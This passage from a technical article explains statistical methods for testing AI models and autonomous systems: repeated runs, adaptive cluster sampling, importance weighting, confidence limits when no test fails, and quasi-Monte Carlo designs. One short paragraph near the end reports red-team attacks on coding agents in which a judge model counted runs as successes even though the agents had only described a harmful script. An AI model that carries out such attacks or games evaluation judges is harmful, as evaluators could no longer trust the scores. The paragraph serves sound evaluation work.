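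where p is a prompt's own chance of failing. More runs reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. Repeating prompts makes sense if new ones are expensive to write, if the tester needs to know how reliable a particular prompt is, or if the surrogate model needs an estimate of the noise.

Repeated runs are also unavoidable when the set of questions is fixed, as in a benchmark. The tester can then treat each question as a group and apply Neyman allocation to the runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes running every question a few times, estimating the standard deviation σ of each question's results, and dividing the remaining runs in proportion to σ.

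A question that passes all its first runs has an estimated σ of zero, so this procedure gives it no more runs. But a question that fails 5% of the time passes five runs in a row 77% of the time, so the procedure would often stop testing such a question before any failure appears.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling the early results of all questions in one statistical model, so that no question's estimated σ is exactly zero. Every question also gets at least one further run. In tests on six models and 18 groups of benchmark questions, the method reduced the variance of the average score, compared with equal repetition, by 12.8% with eight runs per question and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing every σ in advance would have reduced it by about 60%, so the method achieved about a fifth of the possible reduction with eight runs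 and just over half with 64.

### Testing the neighbours of each failure

Groups are less useful when failures form small clusters whose locations nobody knows. Biologists have the same problem when they count rare animals that live in herds. Thompson's solution, in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989), is to divide the area into squares and survey a few at random. Whenever a square contains an animal, the surveyor also checks the four squares that share a side with it, and repeats this until the cluster is surrounded by empty squares. In Thompson's example, an initial sample of 10 squares out of 400 grows to 45.

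One of Thompson's examples records only whether each square is occupied, like a pass-or-fail score. Of the 400 squares, 21 (5.25%) are occupied, in three clusters of 4, 6 and 11. A search that starts from 10 random squares checks an average of 18.3 squares and finds an average of 3.9 occupied ones. A random sample of the same total size would include about one.

But the share of checked squares that are occupied is now misleading. Over many such searches, it would be about 22%, four times the true share, because the search adds squares only after finding an occupied one, and many of the added squares are also occupied.

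Thompson gives several estimators that correct this. The simplest replaces each initial result with the average over its cluster. With pass-or-fail scores, all members of a cluster have the same score, so this is just the share of initial tests that failed. A better estimator uses the size of each cluster. If N is the number of squares, n₁ the number of initial squares and m the size of a cluster, the chance that the initial sample hits the cluster is

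π = 1 − C(N − m, n₁) / C(N, n₁)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated failure rate is the sum of m / (Nπ) over all the clusters found.

Suppose one of the 10 initial squares lands in the cluster of six, which has seven empty neighbours. The full search then covers 22 squares, of which six (27%) are occupied. The initial sample alone gives an estimate of 10%. The chance of hitting this cluster was 14.2%, so the better estimator gives 6 / (400 × 0.142), or 10.6%. Both estimators are too high in this search but right on average, because many other searches find nothing.

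For pass-or-fail scores, neighbour testing is good at finding failures but poor at measuring how common they are. With 10 initial squares, even the better estimator has 72% more variance than a random sample of the same total size. The variances are equal at about 50 initial squares, when the search covers 76 squares on average, or almost a fifth of the area, which test campaigns rarely reach.

Graded scores suit adaptive cluster sampling better because the extra tests show how much the scores vary within a cluster. In an example where only nine squares were occupied, each by 1 to 86 animals, the method was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as random sampling.

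To use the estimators, a tester has to define which tests are neighbours before seeing any results, and if A is a neighbour of B, B must be a neighbour of A. In the driving campaign, the tester can divide the square of settings into cells. For prompts, the tester can define neighbours as all prompts within a certain distance of each other in the embedding, but not as each prompt's ten nearest, because A can be among B's ten nearest without B being among A's. If a language model keeps writing new variations on a failing prompt, there is no fixed set of neighbours, so the correction cannot be applied.

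The number of tests is also hard to predict, since one large cluster can use up the budget. Later designs give the tester more control. In *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy* (2021), Salehi and Smith leave an area after a set number of empty units and continue where they find rare ones. In *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations* (2023), Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues go through a list in order and always test the next person after a positive case. They designed this for tuberculosis surveys, which can cost millions of dollars and find very few cases. A survey in Vietnam found 221 cases among 61,763 people.

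A tester could apply Salehi and Smith's idea to topics, but a topic with a 5% failure rate would pass all of its first five tests 77% of the time. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) warns that neighbour testing needs some prior knowledge of the population's structure, perhaps from a preliminary survey. A tester who already has useful groups can combine them with neighbour testing, as in Thompson's *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989).

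### Correcting an adaptive campaign's failure rate

Whenever tests are chosen to find failures, the share that fail is higher than the failure rate in use. More than half of the runway tests by Moss and colleagues failed, although the estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%.

If the tester chose inputs at random but with unequal chances, importance weights can correct the bias. Each result gets a weight of p(x) / q(x), where p(x) is how common the input is in real use and q(x) is how likely the tester was to choose it. Suppose low sun makes up 20% of driving but 80% of a campaign's 100 tests, and the car fails 10% of the time in low sun and 1% of the time otherwise. The tests produce 8.2 failures on average, a rate of 8.2%, but the true rate in real use is 2.8%. Weighting each low-sun failure by 0.25 and each other failure by 4 gives the true rate, (8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4) / 100 = 2.8%.

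The corrected estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 1.65 for 100 random tests. The campaign found almost three times as many failures but measured the failure rate less precisely, because a single failure outside low-sun conditions moves the estimate by four points.

In an adaptive campaign, the chances change after every test. The active testing method of Berrada and colleagues handles this by giving the m-th of M tests from a pool of N prompts the weight

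v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the chance that the method had of choosing that prompt at that step. If every remaining prompt was equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Prompts that the method was unlikely to choose get larger weights.

The formula works only if every remaining prompt had some chance of selection. A search that always runs the prompt with the highest expected improvement gives every other prompt no chance, so no weights can correct its results. The tester has to build in randomness beforehand, for instance by sampling prompts in proportion to the acquisition function instead of taking its maximum. Berrada and colleagues also derive a way to judge the corrected estimate's accuracy from a single campaign. Their approximate 95% intervals for its error contained the true value 88% of the time, so they were somewhat too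 narrow.

A surrogate model can also estimate the failure rate directly, as ProEval does, but the estimate then depends on the model being right.

The simplest solution is to estimate the failure rate from the initial design alone, provided that the design was random and its size was fixed in advance. If the tester instead stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of tests, a true rate of 1% will be estimated as 4.7% on average. The tester can also combine the initial results with weighted later ones. Shen and colleagues show that in their two-stage method, the combined estimate stays unbiased if the tester chooses the weight of each stage before testing and uses fresh runs in the second stage.

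None of this helps if the scores are wrong. Saban describes attacks on coding agents in which a judge model reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the target system. The test environment recorded no network commands, because the agents had described the harmful script without running it.

### What do zero failures prove?

If the failure rate is θ, then n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

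θ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 tests all pass, the failure rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. If only 20 tests are run and all pass, it is probably below 14%. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit for 100 tests rises to about 3.3%.

The rule uses the number of independent inputs, not the number of runs. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, running 20 prompts five times each provides no more evidence than running them once, and the limit is still 14%.

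The rule does not apply to an ordinary Halton sequence, because its points are fixed and repeating the campaign would give the same result. In the pedestrian tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the largest empty box among 100 Halton points covered 4.1% of the space. A failure region filling almost all of that box would exceed the 3% limit, yet the tests would find no failures. Failure regions of other shapes can be much larger and still contain none of the points, for instance if they surround the points without touching them.

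Random scrambling makes the share of failed tests an unbiased estimate of the failure rate θ. But the test points still depend on one another, so the probability that all n tests pass is not (1 − θ)ⁿ, as it would be if they were independent.

*Sufficient Conditions for Central Limit Theorems and Confidence Intervals* (2024) describes comparing the averages from several independent scramblings as the usual way to measure the error. This also fails when every test passes, because all the averages are zero and so is the estimated error. A tester who expects few failures and wants an upper limit on the failure rate should therefore set aside some independent random tests and apply the rule of three to those alone.

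### How accurate are evenly spread tests for pass-or-fail scores?

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality gives no finite error bound when the failure region has a diagonal or curved edge. Even for a rectangular region, the bound can be useless. A rectangle that doesn't touch the edges of the square has a variation of 4, and the first six Halton points have a star discrepancy of 0.42, so the inequality guarantees only that the estimated failure rate is within 167 percentage points of the true rate.

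Better results exist for scrambled sequences of the Sobol' type. He and Wang (2015), in *On the Convergence Rate of Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo for Discontinuous Functions*, proved that if the edge of the failure region is reasonably regular, the typical error shrinks at least about as fast as

n^(−1/2 − 1/(4d − 2))

where d is the number of parameters. For random tests the rate is n^(−1/2), so the gain is the second term in the exponent, which becomes small as parameters are added. The table shows how many times more tests it takes to reduce the error to a tenth at these rates.

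| | Exponent | Increase in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | −0.50 | 100 times |
| Scrambled, 2 parameters | −0.67 | 32 times |
| Scrambled, 5 parameters | −0.56 | 63 times |
| Scrambled, 10 parameters | −0.53 | 79 times |

These rates describe long campaigns. The full bound, which He (2017) restates in *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities*, also has an unknown constant and a logarithmic factor. Leaving out the constants, the bound for two parameters and 100 tests is 0.13, compared with 0.10 for random tests. The theorem therefore does not prove that spreading 100 tests evenly helps.

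Spreading tests evenly probably does help with two parameters, and a simpler design shows why. This design divides the square into 100 equal cells and runs one test at a random point in each. A cell entirely inside or outside the failure region gives the same result wherever the test falls, so only cells on the region's edge contribute to the error. If the region is a disc with a radius of 0.2, its edge crosses about 16 cells, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1.4 points. With 100 fully random tests, it would be 3.3 points.

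With ten parameters, cutting each range in half creates 1,024 cells, so 100 tests leave most of them empty. This matters less when a failure depends on only a few parameters. He shows that the rate at which the error shrinks then depends on the number of parameters along which the failure region's edge is irregular. A region with a curved edge in two of ten parameters has the two-parameter rate, and one whose edges are all parallel to the axes has a rate close to n^(−1).
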